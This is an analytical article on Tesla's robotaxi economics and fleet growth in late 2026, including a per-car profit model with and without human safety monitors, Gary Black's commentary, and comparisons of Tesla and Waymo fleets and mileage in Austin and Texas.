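### Cars supplied by private owners

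Musk's most ambitious version of the growth argument relies on customers' own cars rather than the Cybercab. For years he has said that Tesla owners will be able to add their cars to the Robotaxi network when they aren't using them and earn money from the rides, which would give Tesla a fleet it didn't have to pay for.

Teslarati reported that Gary Black predicted fewer than half of owners would join, because people would not want strangers using their cars. He may well be right, but the plan doesn't need half. Tesla had 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving in mid-2026. If 5% of those subscribers took part, they would supply 74,000 cars, many times the size of Waymo's fleet.

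The larger obstacle is that the software in customers' cars still requires a driver who watches the road. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla, on its earnings call of 21 October 2026, promised customers unsupervised driving by the middle of 2027, instead of its usual "end of next year". Tesla would presumably also have to accept responsibility for crashes, and Electrek thinks it may never do so.

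Older Teslas may never qualify as robotaxis. Tesla told JPMorgan that its current onboard computer, HW4, can handle unsupervised driving. It made the same promise for years about the previous computer, HW3, but cars with HW3 now receive a reduced version of the software.

Tesla said on the October call that it was trying to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Dow asked what a private buyer would do with a car that has no steering wheel and no software approved for unsupervised use. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said all the Cybercabs then being built at the Texas factory were going into the company's own fleet, and Musk added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs in the future too.

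JPMorgan now gives the private-owner plan almost no weight. In September 2026 Gupta projected that Tesla would earn about $320 billion in robotaxi revenue in 2035, with roughly $314 billion from cars Tesla owns and only about $5 billion from customers' cars. Duprey (2026) concluded in *The Tesla Network Is Dead* that this would make Tesla more like a scaled-up Waymo than a software company. Musk had said much the same in July, telling investors he expected Tesla to be "vertically integrated with Robotaxi".

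Tesla would keep nearly all the fares under that plan, but it would have to pay for the cars. A million Cybercabs at $30,000 each would cost $30 billion, more than the company's 2026 capital budget of a little over $25 billion.

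## Gary Black's argument about safety monitors and profit

A company that owns its robotaxis makes money only if each car earns more than it costs to run. When a safety monitor rides in the car, their wage is probably the largest of those costs. Gary Black, managing partner of the investment firm The Future Fund and a regular commentator on Tesla, has argued since 2025 that robotaxis with monitors prove little.

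### What Black said, and when

Black was initially confident about the technology. On 22 June 2025, the day Tesla opened its Austin service, he wrote "Of course it will work" in a post on Gary Black Tracker (2025), reasoning that Musk would not otherwise have gone ahead. His doubts were about what the business would be worth once other companies could do the same thing.

By August, some of Tesla's supporters predicted that its robotaxis would put Uber out of business. Black replied on August 7 that Tesla still needed a safety driver in every car, while five other companies, including Waymo, Baidu and Zoox, did not. His post on Gary Black Tracker also cited the FSD Community Tracker, where Tesla's software went 449 miles between critical disengagements, against 10,000 to 17,000 for Waymo, Baidu and others. Black apologised for the data, and the comparison is rough because Tesla's figure came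 from owners who chose to log their drives.

On 12 November 2025, Black called the removal of monitors "the next major catalyst" for Tesla's shares because it "would signal an imminent scale up" (Jain, 2025, *Gary Black Says This Is The Next Major Catalyst For TSLA Stock*). He counted about 150 cars, which must include the Bay Area, since Austin had only about 30. By then, the community tracker's figure for the newest software had risen to nearly 4,000 miles between critical disengagements.

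Sri (2026), in *Gary Black Pushes Back On Musk's Autonomy Hype*, an article last updated the following March, reports that later that month Black wanted Tesla to remove its safety drivers and show "99.999% efficacy", which he defined as one critical disengagement per 10,000 miles. But one per 10,000 miles is 99.99%, and 99.999% would be one per 100,000. His definition therefore allows ten times as many critical disengagements as his percentage does.

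Tesla had begun a few driverless rides by March 2026. *Gary Black Thinks Waymo's Ojai, Ioniq 5 Robotaxis Can Compete With Tesla* (Shaikh, 2026) quotes Black's post from that month, which said that customers see a robotaxi arriving with a monitor as "by definition supervised". In July he went further and said that investors who counted Tesla's autonomous vehicles or its cities were "deluding themselves". Benzinga's *Tesla Trailing Alphabet's Waymo on Robotaxis Without Safety Monitors, Says Gary Black* (2026) reports his figures of 500,000 paid trips a week from about 3,500 Waymos and 4,000 from an estimated 40 Teslas. By these figures, Waymo had more cars and also more weekly trips per car, about 143 compared with Tesla's 100.

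### How the monitor affects profit

In these posts Black treats the monitor mainly as a sign that Tesla has not finished its software. The monitor also affects profit, because robotaxi companies spend heavily on sensors, computers and engineers so that they can stop paying a driver. A company that uses monitors has spent that money and still pays someone to sit in the car.

A company that runs robotaxis with safety monitors is in some ways worse off than Uber. It owns the cars and pays the monitors by the hour, whether or not anyone wants a ride. Uber's drivers bring their own cars and can go home when business is slow.

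The hourly result for one car is:

hourly margin = (fare per mile × paid miles per hour) − (hourly wage ÷ cars per worker) − (running cost per mile × all miles per hour)

"Paid miles" are miles driven with a customer aboard, and "all miles" also include the empty miles between customers. "Cars per worker" is one when each car has a monitor and, once the monitors are gone, the number of cars each remote worker looks after.

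Black's claim that supervised rides don't show the business works is therefore true of one part of the formula, the number of cars one worker can look after. That number determines whether the company has eliminated the cost of a driver. The company can still use monitored rides to measure how much customers will pay, how far the cars drive empty, and what charging and cleaning cost.

### A worked example

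Neither company publishes enough to fill in the formula, so the example combines estimates from several sources with some assumptions:

- The fare is $2.80 a mile. This is roughly what Americans pay for ride-hailing with a human driver, according to the investment firm ARK Invest, whose research Mentat's *The robotaxi penny-a-mile bet* summarises.
- Each car covers 15 miles an hour, including stops and waiting. Live in the Future's *A Car With No Steering Wheel Will Start Charging Passengers Monday*, an August 2026 blog post on robotaxi costs, assumes this speed for 16 hours a day.
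- About 8.8 of those miles are paid. This assumes that Tesla drives 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, the ratio that Hunter College researchers found for Waymo in California.
- The wage is $19.23 an hour, for monitors and remote workers alike. It assumes a salary of $40,000, also from Live in the Future, and 2,080 working hours a year. It leaves out benefits, payroll taxes and holidays.
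- Running a car costs $0.60 a mile. ARK puts Tesla's present Model Y fleet just above that, and Tesla gave JPMorgan a range of 50 to 60 cents.

Tesla has often charged much less than $2.80. Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, simulated more than 94,000 ride requests in the Bay Area in November and December 2025. Molla reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* that Tesla's average fare was $8.17, about half what the other three companies charged for comparable trips. Tesla customers waited nearly 16 minutes on average, compared with three to six for the others. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, thought Tesla was using low fares to gather data and get people used to the brand.

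Tesla was still undercutting Waymo the following spring. Juurikas (2026), in *Robotaxi Report #4*, gives an April fare of $6.15 for 2.25 miles, about 56% below Waymo's. That is $2.73 a mile, but short trips usually cost more per mile than long ones. The second column of results is therefore based on an assumed fare of $1.40, half the ordinary rate, to match the Bay Area discount.

| Staffing | Margin per hour at $2.80 a mile | Margin per hour at $1.40 a mile |
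|---|---|---|
| One monitor per car | −$3.67 | −$15.95 |
| One remote worker per 10 cars | $13.64 | $1.36 |
| One remote worker per 50 cars | $15.18 | $2.90 |

At the ordinary fare, a car takes in $24.56 an hour and costs $9.00 to run, which leaves $15.56 for staff. That isn't enough to pay a safety monitor, but it easily covers a tenth of a remote worker's pay. Over a year of 16-hour days, replacing the monitor with a tenth of a remote worker's time saves about $101,000 per car.

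Going from 10 cars per remote worker to 50 adds only about $9,000. So at ordinary fares, nearly all the benefit comes from removing the employee from the car, and a company with fairly generous remote staffing could still do well. If fares were halved, the number of cars per remote worker would matter much more, because Tesla would need about six to break even.

The revenue estimate looks reasonable. Live in the Future puts Waymo's average fare at $18, and Black's figures imply about 20 trips per Waymo per day. Over 16 hours, that comes to roughly $23 an hour, close to the $24.56 in the example.

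The loss on a monitored car is less certain. Live in the Future estimates that a Model Y costs only 28 cents a mile to run without a monitor. At that cost, a monitored car charging the full fare would make $1.13 an hour. The better-supported conclusion is that the cost of a monitor uses up most or all of what a robotaxi earns.

### The costs that remain without a monitor

Live in the Future breaks its estimates down as follows, in dollars per mile.

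| Cost | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Maintenance | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Insurance | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Remote staff | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Electricity | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total without a monitor | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Safety monitor | none | 0.46 |

On these figures, the monitor makes Tesla's service more expensive than Waymo's, at 74 cents a mile, and removing it makes the service less than half the price. But several of the entries are doubtful.

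The estimate of 46 cents a mile for the monitor is much too low. It spreads one $40,000 salary over 87,600 miles a year, which would take a car 5,840 hours to drive at 15 miles an hour. One full-time employee can't work that many hours, so Tesla would need about 2.8 monitors per car, which raises the cost to $1.28 a mile.

The blog's estimates of Tesla's other costs are probably too low as well. The blog includes no cost for remote staff, although Insurance Journal reported in June 2026 that employees in Austin and the Bay Area could support and operate the cars remotely. It also assumes cheaper insurance for Tesla because insurers have long experience with its consumer cars. Humans were responsible for driving those cars, so insurers can't learn much from that record about what driverless ones will cost in claims.

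If Tesla paid as much as the blog estimates Waymo pays for maintenance, insurance and remote staff, its total cost would be 51 cents a mile, within the range Tesla gave JPMorgan. The estimates for Waymo vary too. Black thinks an Ojai costs $75,000, which would be 15 cents a mile instead of 20 over the 500,000-mile life the blog assumes. ARK puts Waymo's current cost above $1.00 a mile.

ARK's founder, Cathie Wood, is a longtime supporter of Musk, and ARK expects the cost of a Tesla ride to fall to about 20 cents a mile by 2030. Even so, ARK estimates Tesla's current costs at more than twice the blog's figure, which is a good reason to prefer ARK's estimate.

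Robotaxis also need somewhere to be charged, cleaned and checked between rides, work that Uber drivers mostly do unpaid. Musk said in April 2026 that Tesla was using its existing charging stations and service centres but would eventually need dedicated sites. According to Insurance Journal, Tesla has filed plans to add a "robocar" wash and chargers to a service centre in Austin for more than $2 million. It also wants a 35,000-square-foot hub in the Dallas area, where staff would clean and check the cars every day.

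Empty miles earn no fare but cost almost as much as paid ones. Live in the Future subtracts Waymo's cost of 64 cents a mile from a $3.00 fare and gets a margin of $2.36 a mile, which assumes that every mile has a passenger. At 1.71 miles driven per paid mile, the margin falls to about $1.91 per paid mile.

Reducing those unpaid miles would help Tesla more than cutting its remote staff. A car in the worked example would earn another $7.75 an hour if it drove only 1.3 miles for each paid mile, which is an assumed figure. Raising the number of cars per remote worker from 10 to 50 would add $1.54 an hour.

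Idle cars cause a similar problem. A fleet large enough to meet demand on Friday night will have cars sitting unused on Tuesday morning. Sacra's *Robotaxi Profitability Hinges on Utilization* points out that Waymo keeps paying for its vehicles when demand is low, and argues that it needs to raise utilisation, the share of its capacity that it uses, from about 35% to 55%.

Companies can't keep cutting remote staff either. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, expects that no company will do without humans entirely this decade, and probably not in the next. He thinks a company might become profitable by reducing their involvement enough, but that a serious crash could ruin one that reduces it too far. One worker for 50 cars may be plenty on a normal day but far too few during an event like the San Francisco power cut.

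### Monitors as a temporary expense

Tesla never planned to keep its monitors, and Waymo once had people in its cars too. A company still testing its software will lose money on each ride, as a drug company does on a clinical trial. On this view, the monitors' wages are a development cost and weak evidence of how profitable the finished business will be.

The costs support that view. Under the assumptions above, keeping a monitor in one car for 16 hours a day costs about $112,000 a year, or $3.4 million for the 30 cars in Austin in December 2025. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on the results.

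Paying monitors for all 500 cars Musk had promised would have cost only $56 million a year, so the expense can't explain why the fleet was so small.

Tesla could not afford to pay monitors at the scale it is aiming for. Their wages for a million cars would cost $112 billion a year, about as much as Tesla's entire annual revenue at that quarter's rate. The monitors barely affected Tesla's finances in 2025, but nearly all the value investors saw in the service depended on removing them. Black was therefore right to treat them more as evidence about the future than as a current expense.

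Black's prediction that removing safety monitors would signal rapid growth was fairly accurate, depending on what counts as removal. Tesla gave its first driverless rides in January 2026, but five months later it still had only 59 cars in Texas. Investors who bought shares on the January news because they expected immediate fleet growth were too early. But Black had written about removing monitors from the whole fleet. Bonk reported that this seemed to have happened in Austin in August, and the rapid growth began within weeks.

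Waymo's accounts suggest that operating without safety monitors isn't enough to make a company profitable. Live in the Future divided its estimate of Waymo's accumulated losses by 20 million lifetime rides and got about $250 per ride, compared with $330 five months earlier. The blog acknowledges that most of this money is already spent and doesn't affect whether the next ride makes a profit. But Waymo will have to earn it back for Alphabet to get a return on its investment, and Tesla has its own development costs to recover.

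### Black's turn to competition

As Tesla removed the safety monitors, Black put more weight on competition. On 30 August 2026 he wrote that Wall Street expects Tesla to achieve unsupervised driving "at about the same time as a handful of others", so the technology will "quickly become a commodity". Benzinga's *Gary Black Says Wall Street's Tesla Robotaxi Skepticism Comes Down to Market* (2026) reports that he compared the optimists' forecasts with an old prediction that Tesla would sell 20 million electric cars a year by 2030.

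Two days later he said that Waymo, WeRide, Baidu and Zoox were together completing more than a million paid driverless rides a week, according to Benzinga's *Gary Black Warns Tesla Risks Falling Behind in the Self-Driving Race* (2026). He called autonomy "table stakes", meaning that every carmaker will need it just to compete.

Black's emphasis had changed more than his view. He had used the same phrase on the day the Austin service opened, and he was already sceptical about the profits before that. In April 2025 he calculated that taking all of Uber's and Lyft's profits would add only $1.50 to Tesla's annual earnings per share, as Benzinga's *Tesla's 'Marketing Skills Remain Its Achilles Heel,' Says Gary Black* (2025) reported.

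That calculation is too pessimistic if fares hold up, because a driverless company would keep the share of each fare that Uber and Lyft pass to their drivers. That share is large, though the company would also have to pay for the cars. If fares fall, the calculation is reasonable, because the savings on drivers would go to passengers instead of shareholders.

With one remote worker for every ten cars, the car in the worked example breaks even at about $1.25 a mile. Competition between two or three companies with plenty of cars could push fares down to that level. In a December 2024 post quoted by Teslarati, Black assumed a fare of $1 a mile when he estimated what owners might earn by lending their cars to Tesla. He assumed 25 six-mile trips a day, with the owner keeping 75% of the fares, and estimated about $40,000 a year. If the car cost 60 cents a mile to run and had the same share of empty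 driving as Waymo, it would cost more to run than passengers paid, before the owner received anything.

If Tesla reaches its long-run cost target of about 30 cents a mile, the break-even fare falls to about 73 cents and a $1 fare becomes profitable. The argument about competition is therefore stronger against today's Model Ys than against the cheaper fleet Tesla hopes to build. It is also a better long-term argument than the one about monitors, because Waymo can still cut its fares even if Tesla removes its monitors.

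### When Musk expects a profit

Musk has said the robotaxi business won't be profitable until at least 2027, according to Insurance Journal. The forecast is modest by his standards, and it gives no latest date for reaching profit.

Musk has been bolder about the technology. *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 4 December 2026) reports that he expects it to work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Even if he is right, Tesla would need enough cars, enough customers and permission to operate before it earned much from robotaxis.

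Musk also wants a ride to eventually cost about as much as a bus ticket. If Tesla spends 60 cents a mile and drives the same share of its miles empty as Waymo, a six-mile trip costs it about $6.16, excluding remote staff. At Tesla's target of 30 cents a mile, the same trip would cost it $3.08. To charge bus fares without losing money, Tesla would have to meet its cost target and also drive far fewer empty miles.

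A "profit" in 2027 could mean that each car covers its own costs, which looks achievable without monitors if Tesla charges close to the ordinary fare. It could also mean that the whole business repays what Tesla spends on developing and expanding it, which is much harder. A thousand cars each earning $13.64 an hour for 16 hours a day would bring in about $80 million a year. Tesla made a net profit of $787 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 43% from a year earlier.

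Investors may find it hard to tell whether Tesla has met even the easier target. Tesla does not report robotaxi revenue separately but includes it in "Services and Other", along with repairs, charging and Full Self-Driving subscriptions. That segment grew by 50% in the second quarter of 2026, when Tesla had only a few dozen robotaxis in Texas.

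## How many cars each company has in Austin

Tesla probably has more robotaxis in Austin than Waymo now, though it had about a seventh as many in December 2025. No single count is conclusive. Volunteers count the Teslas they see, the state's register covers all of Texas, and each company releases figures when it chooses to. Because these counts measure different things, comparing them carelessly can make either company appear far ahead.

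### Counting cars by sight

Until May 2026, outsiders had to count Tesla's cars themselves. Electrek's *Tesla announces 50% increase in Austin Robotaxi, but 50% from what?* used car sightings and images of Tesla's control room to estimate that Tesla started with 15 to 20 cars, so the 50% increase brought the fleet to about 30 at most by late summer 2025.

Robotaxi Tracker made the counting more systematic. McKanna, then an engineering student at Texas A&M University, had reverse-engineered Tesla's app to track when rides were available, Electrek reported on 22 December 2025. By that day the site had found 32 different Model Ys in Austin. Three weeks earlier it had found 29, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025). Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Fleet Is Only 34 Cars* gives a count of 34 from around the time Tesla began testing cars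 with nobody inside.

Anyone who spots a new robotaxi can submit its number plate and at least one photo, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*. An administrator checks the entry for fakes and duplicates before adding the car. The site records when people first and last saw each car and leaves test vehicles out of its main figure.

The site's growth chart for Tesla counts every car that people have ever found, so it can include cars that have since been withdrawn. For its mileage estimates, the site treats a car as active until 30 days after the last sighting. Under that rule, a withdrawn car can count as active for up to 30 days, and a working car can be left out if nobody photographs it for a month.

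The volunteers found nearly all of Tesla's cars while the fleet was small. When Texas published its first official count in late May 2026, it listed 42 Teslas, and Robotaxi Tracker listed 39 driverless ones, according to InsideEVs. But EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) estimated that perhaps 20 of them, about half, were in use. Volunteers have probably missed a larger share since the autumn, when Tesla began adding hundreds of cars at a time.

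Robotaxi Tracker also estimates how many Teslas are working at once from the waiting times in Tesla's app. It checks the wait at fixed points across the service area and converts each wait into the distance a car could drive in that time. If two points are too far apart for one car to account for both waits, at least two cars must be working. The lower limit is the number of points in the largest set where this is true of every pair. The upper limit is the smallest number of cars that could account for all the waits if each car stood at one of the points. The site's main estimate is the geometric mean of the two limits, which is the square root of their product, so limits of 4 and 9 would give 6.

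Withdrawn cars don't affect this estimate, so it is a useful check on the list of sightings. But it leaves out cars that are charging or outside the sampled area, and it will be wrong if Tesla's app overstates the waits.

The site's data on Waymo is much weaker because its users have found only some of the company's cars. Its growth chart for Waymo therefore relies on figures from the company and large news outlets. Comparing the two fleets on the site means comparing the number of Teslas people have seen with the number of Waymos reported by the company or the news outlets.

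### The Texas law and its register

In 2025, the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which tightened the state's light rules for self-driving vehicles. A company now needs state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially in vehicles without a human driver.

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but at first it only let state agencies start writing the rules. The last of those rules took effect on 27 February 2026, and the state could enforce the authorisation requirement 90 days later, on 28 May, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The DMV grants the authorisations and keeps the public register of authorised vehicles. It opened applications that spring, according to its *Automated Vehicle Application System* (2026), and Waymo had its authorisation by 5 May.

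Companies certify themselves. The application form asks for basic contact details, and the company then acknowledges a written statement that its vehicles:

- can obey the state's traffic and motor vehicle laws
- carry the required recording device
- have an automated driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as stopping safely, if that system fails
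- have a Texas title and registration
- have enough liability insurance

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan for how emergency crews should deal with its cars.

Texas defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or Level 5 driving. By listing its cars, Tesla therefore told the state that they could drive themselves at Level 4, a claim it had avoided making clearly in 2025. The listing is weak evidence of how well the cars drive, because the department describes no driving test or minimum safety record that a company must meet first.

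The Texas DMV can later suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation, but only if the vehicle has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. The department says it is unlikely to act on lesser complaints. It must first give the company time to correct the problem, and the company can then appeal. If the appeal isn't heard within 60 days, the authorisation comes back into force. The public can complain through an online process that the department launched as enforcement began, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

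The first count included 577 vehicles from Waymo, 42 from Tesla, 317 from Avride, 47 from Nuro and 35 from Zoox, according to Quartz (2026). Avride and Nuro are smaller companies that work with Uber. Each company formally declared its own vehicles, so these figures were much firmer than any available in 2025, but they still have several weaknesses as a measure of the Austin fleets.

The main limitation of the register is that it doesn't record where a car operates, and both companies were also operating elsewhere in Texas. Tesla had recently expanded to Dallas and Houston, according to Insurance Journal. Waymo had opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). A separate Austin register is unlikely, because the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* restricts regulation by local governments.

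Some Teslas may also have been missing from the register in its early months. The rules apply to vehicles operating "without a human driver" (Texas DMV, 2025), so Tesla may not have had to list cars with an employee at the wheel. Tesla registered 42 cars, close to the 39 driverless ones on Robotaxi Tracker, which suggests that it mostly listed the cars it ran without monitors.

Later the register probably overstated the working fleet instead. Companies add and delete their own vehicles, and the authorisation is free, so a company has little reason to wait until a car is ready for passengers before listing it. Tesla's list grew in large batches. It had 573 Cybercabs from the end of October until the afternoon of 17 November, when Tesla added 200 at once, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Around the same time, a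 video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a car park in Dallas, where the Cybercab service had not yet opened.

With that batch, Tesla had 1,507 registered vehicles in Texas (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys), compared with Waymo's 1,321. Tesla had first moved ahead on 10 November, but Waymo regained the lead and was 15 cars ahead just before the batch arrived.

Tesla added another 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving, 26 November, its largest addition in a single day, which brought the total to 1,107. Hale contrasts that total with the 518 cars that riders had logged by 29 November. The contrast slightly exaggerates how many cars were idle, because riders had had only three days to find the newest 285. Riders had logged about 63% of the other 822, and some of the rest were probably carrying passengers who didn't report them.

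### What the companies report

The only figures for Waymo's fleet in Austin alone come from the company. Waymo had 300 vehicles there in April 2026, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives the figure for 1 September as "over 300", citing a city-by-city breakdown by Bloomberg, and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. The Austin fleet had tripled between September 2025 and April 2026, but it seems to have grown much more slowly over that summer, while Waymo was building up its service in other Texas cities.

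Like Tesla, Waymo registers more cars than it reports in service. The same breakdown lists 100 cars in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and "dozens" in San Antonio, so with Austin the four Texas fleets total roughly 500. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry*, a website that copies the state's records, shows 736 Waymo vehicles registered on that day. Some of the difference may be rounding, since "over 300" could mean 340. The rest may be cars that Waymo was testing or preparing for service.

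Tesla's most recent figure for Austin is from October 2026, when it reported more than 300 Cybercabs in operation there, according to *特斯拉得州Cybercab注册量达1107辆，感恩节单日注册285辆* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The figure excludes the Model Ys that Tesla also runs in Austin. It is unclear whether "in operation" means that a car carried passengers that day or only that it was available to carry them.

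Mileage offers a rough check on Tesla's figure. Waymo's 300 or so Austin cars together averaged about 406,000 miles a week in the spring, or roughly 1,350 each. Lambert reports that Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in the week ending 18 October. At Waymo's rate, that would take about 325 cars, so Tesla's figure is believable. Including the Model Ys, Tesla probably had more than 325 cars in use and drove each of them somewhat less than Waymo did.

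### The counts side by side

The table puts the main figures in order of date. A dash means that the source gives no comparable figure for that company.

| Date | Tesla | Waymo | Area | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | About 10 | – | Austin | Opening fleet, all with monitors | TechCrunch |
| Early September 2025 | About 30 at most | More than 100 | Austin | Outside estimate for Tesla; company figure for Waymo | Molla |
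| 1 December 2025 | 29 | – | Austin | Cars that people had seen | CleanTechnica |
| Late December 2025 | About 30 | About 200 | Austin | Sightings for Tesla; company figure for Waymo | Ewing |
| March 2026 | 4 to 8 | – | Austin | Driverless cars only | Electrek |
| April 2026 | – | 300 | Austin | Company figure | Axios |
| 28 May 2026 | 42 | 577 | Texas | Registered vehicles | Insurance Journal |
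| End of May 2026 | About 20 | – | Texas | Driverless cars in active use | EVXL |
| Late June 2026 | 84 | 640 | Texas | Registered vehicles | Texas register |
| July 2026 | About 40 | About 3,500 | Whole country | Gary Black's figures for cars without monitors | Benzinga |
| 1 September 2026 | – | 736 | Texas | Registered vehicles | Platform Aeronaut |
| 1 September 2026 | – | More than 300 | Austin | Company figure | Herger |
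| Early September 2026 | More than 200 | More than 4,000 | Whole country | Driverless robotaxis | The Texas Tribune |
| October 2026 | More than 300 | – | Austin | Cybercabs only, company figure | 金融界 |
| 17 November 2026 | 1,507 | 1,321 | Texas | Registered vehicles | IT之家 |
| 29 November 2026 | 1,107 | – | Texas | Registered Cybercabs only | Hale |
| 29 November 2026 | 518 | – | Texas | Cybercabs that riders had logged | Hale |

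Rows are comparable only if they cover the same area and count the same thing. Comparing Tesla's 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas with Waymo's 300 cars in Austin would suggest that Tesla led by almost four to one, while comparing Tesla's 300 Cybercabs in Austin with Waymo's 4,000 cars nationally would suggest that Waymo led by 13 to one.

The register provides the most consistent counts over time. Between 28 May and 17 November, Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew 36-fold, while Waymo's grew 2.3-fold. Tesla may be listing cars earlier than it used to, which would explain part of its growth. But most of the growth must be real, since riders had logged more than 500 Cybercabs, a model that carried no paying passengers before September.

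Black's July estimate was 40 Teslas nationwide, but the register had listed 84 in Texas alone a few weeks earlier. About half the registered cars may have been idle, as EVXL had estimated in May, or Black may have used an old number.

EVXL also predicted in May that Tesla would not have 1,000 active driverless robotaxis in Texas by the end of 2026, because Tesla would have to multiply its working fleet by 50 in seven months. By late November Tesla had well over 1,000 on the register, but the number in active use was probably still somewhat lower. The prediction was much too pessimistic about the pace of growth, but it could still prove correct, which may depend on how strictly one defines "active".

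### Whether Tesla has passed Waymo in Austin

Tesla now has more cars than Waymo on the Texas register. No one has published comparable figures for the two companies in Austin, so comparing their fleets there depends on an estimate for each.

Riders had logged 518 of Tesla's Cybercabs by 29 November. Cybercabs were operating only in Austin and Dallas, and the Dallas service was little more than a week old. If no more than 100 of the logged cars were in Dallas, at least 418 were in Austin. Tesla also had some of its 734 registered Model Ys in Austin.

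The latest figure for Waymo's Austin fleet, just over 300 cars, is nearly three months old. If the fleet hasn't grown since, Tesla has more Cybercabs in Austin than Waymo has cars. But Waymo added 585 vehicles to the Texas register between 1 September and 17 November, and some of them presumably went to Austin. If Austin still has about 41% of Waymo's registered fleet, Waymo now has around 540 cars there. To match that, Tesla would need about 120 working Model Ys in Austin in addition to its Cybercabs, or one in six of the Model Ys it has registered in Texas. It seems likely that Tesla has that many there, since Austin is its oldest market.

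Waymo could still have more cars in Austin than Tesla if it sent most of its 585 new cars there. Sending all of them would give it nearly 900 in the city. Nothing in the register rules that out, though it would be an odd choice when Waymo had only 100 cars in Dallas and fewer in Houston, two larger cities it had just entered.

There is perhaps an 80% chance that Tesla had more working robotaxis in Austin than Waymo by the end of November. Tesla probably moved ahead in October or November. A current Austin figure from Waymo would remove most of the doubt.

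A Cybercab also has half as many passenger seats as a Waymo, so 418 Cybercabs can carry about as many people at once as 209 Waymos. Any lead Tesla has in number of cars is therefore smaller in passenger capacity, though this makes no difference to customers travelling alone or in pairs.

Nationally, Waymo's fleet remains far larger than Tesla's. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that Waymo had 4,000 cars in October and intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using part of the $5 billion it had just borrowed. That would mean adding about 1,100 cars a month. Tesla added 534 Cybercabs to the Texas register in the ten days from 17 to 26 November, but it has not yet kept up that pace for a full month.

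## Miles driven, waiting times and service areas

At the end of 2025, Tesla was even further behind Waymo in miles driven than in fleet size. Mileage is a better measure of how much work each fleet does, because a fleet count treats a car parked at a depot the same as one that carries passengers all day. Fleet counts also leave out how long customers wait and where the cars will take them.

Waymo had driven 10.7 million rider-only miles in Austin by the end of that December. Tesla's robotaxis had covered about 700,000 paid miles through November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo's total was about 14 times Tesla's, though its fleet was only about seven times as large. Waymo's earlier start explains part of the difference. Its total also includes miles its cars drove empty, while Tesla's includes only paid miles, all of which were monitored.

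### The October week in Austin

In the week ending 18 October 2026, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor, 30% more than the week before. The week's total exceeded the 380,000 driverless miles Tesla had reported for the whole country in July. Waymo averaged about 406,000 miles a week in Austin from April to June. Lambert explained that Robotaxi Tracker charted the two figures together, taking Tesla's from its weekly safety report and Waymo's from its quarterly data.

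Tesla leads by only 8% on that chart, which favors Tesla by comparing its best week ever with Waymo's weekly average. If Waymo's mileage varied by 8% from week to week, its best week that spring may have exceeded Tesla's. The Waymo figure was also about four months old, so it excludes any growth over the summer.

That growth may have been small. Waymo's national total rose from 170.7 million rider-only miles at the end of December to 271.3 million at the end of June. Waymo drove 50.7 million of the added miles in the second quarter, so it must have driven about 49.9 million in the first, which means its quarterly mileage grew by less than 2%. Its Austin fleet also seems to have changed little between April and September.

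If Waymo's Austin mileage was equally steady, Tesla drove more miles that week. If Waymo's mileage had instead grown by a fifth since the spring, to about 487,000 miles a week, Waymo was still ahead, but Tesla would have passed it with one more week of 30% growth. So Tesla probably drives more miles in Austin now. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the figures needed to check this should appear around the end of March 2027.

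### The national gap, and Tesla's ten million miles

Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million rider-only miles a week in the second quarter, seven times the 558,000 that Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its entire driverless network, according to Lambert.

Tesla has since announced a much larger total, saying on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't explain whether this included supervised rides or testing before the service opened.

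The recent growth implied by the milestone depends on which miles Tesla counted. Tesla had reached one million driverless miles by 3 September. Even if it had matched its best week every week until 18 October, it would have had only about 4.6 million by then. To reach 10 million driverless miles by 2 December, it would have had to average at least 840,000 a week from 18 October, 1.5 times its best week up to that date.

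If the total includes monitored rides, Tesla needed less growth to reach it. Tesla had driven 2.4 million paid miles by the middle of 2026, according to Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), and about two million of those must have been with an employee aboard. Subtracting them lowers the minimum to about 530,000 miles a week, a rate Tesla had already reached in October. So the announcement is consistent with rapid growth but doesn't prove it.

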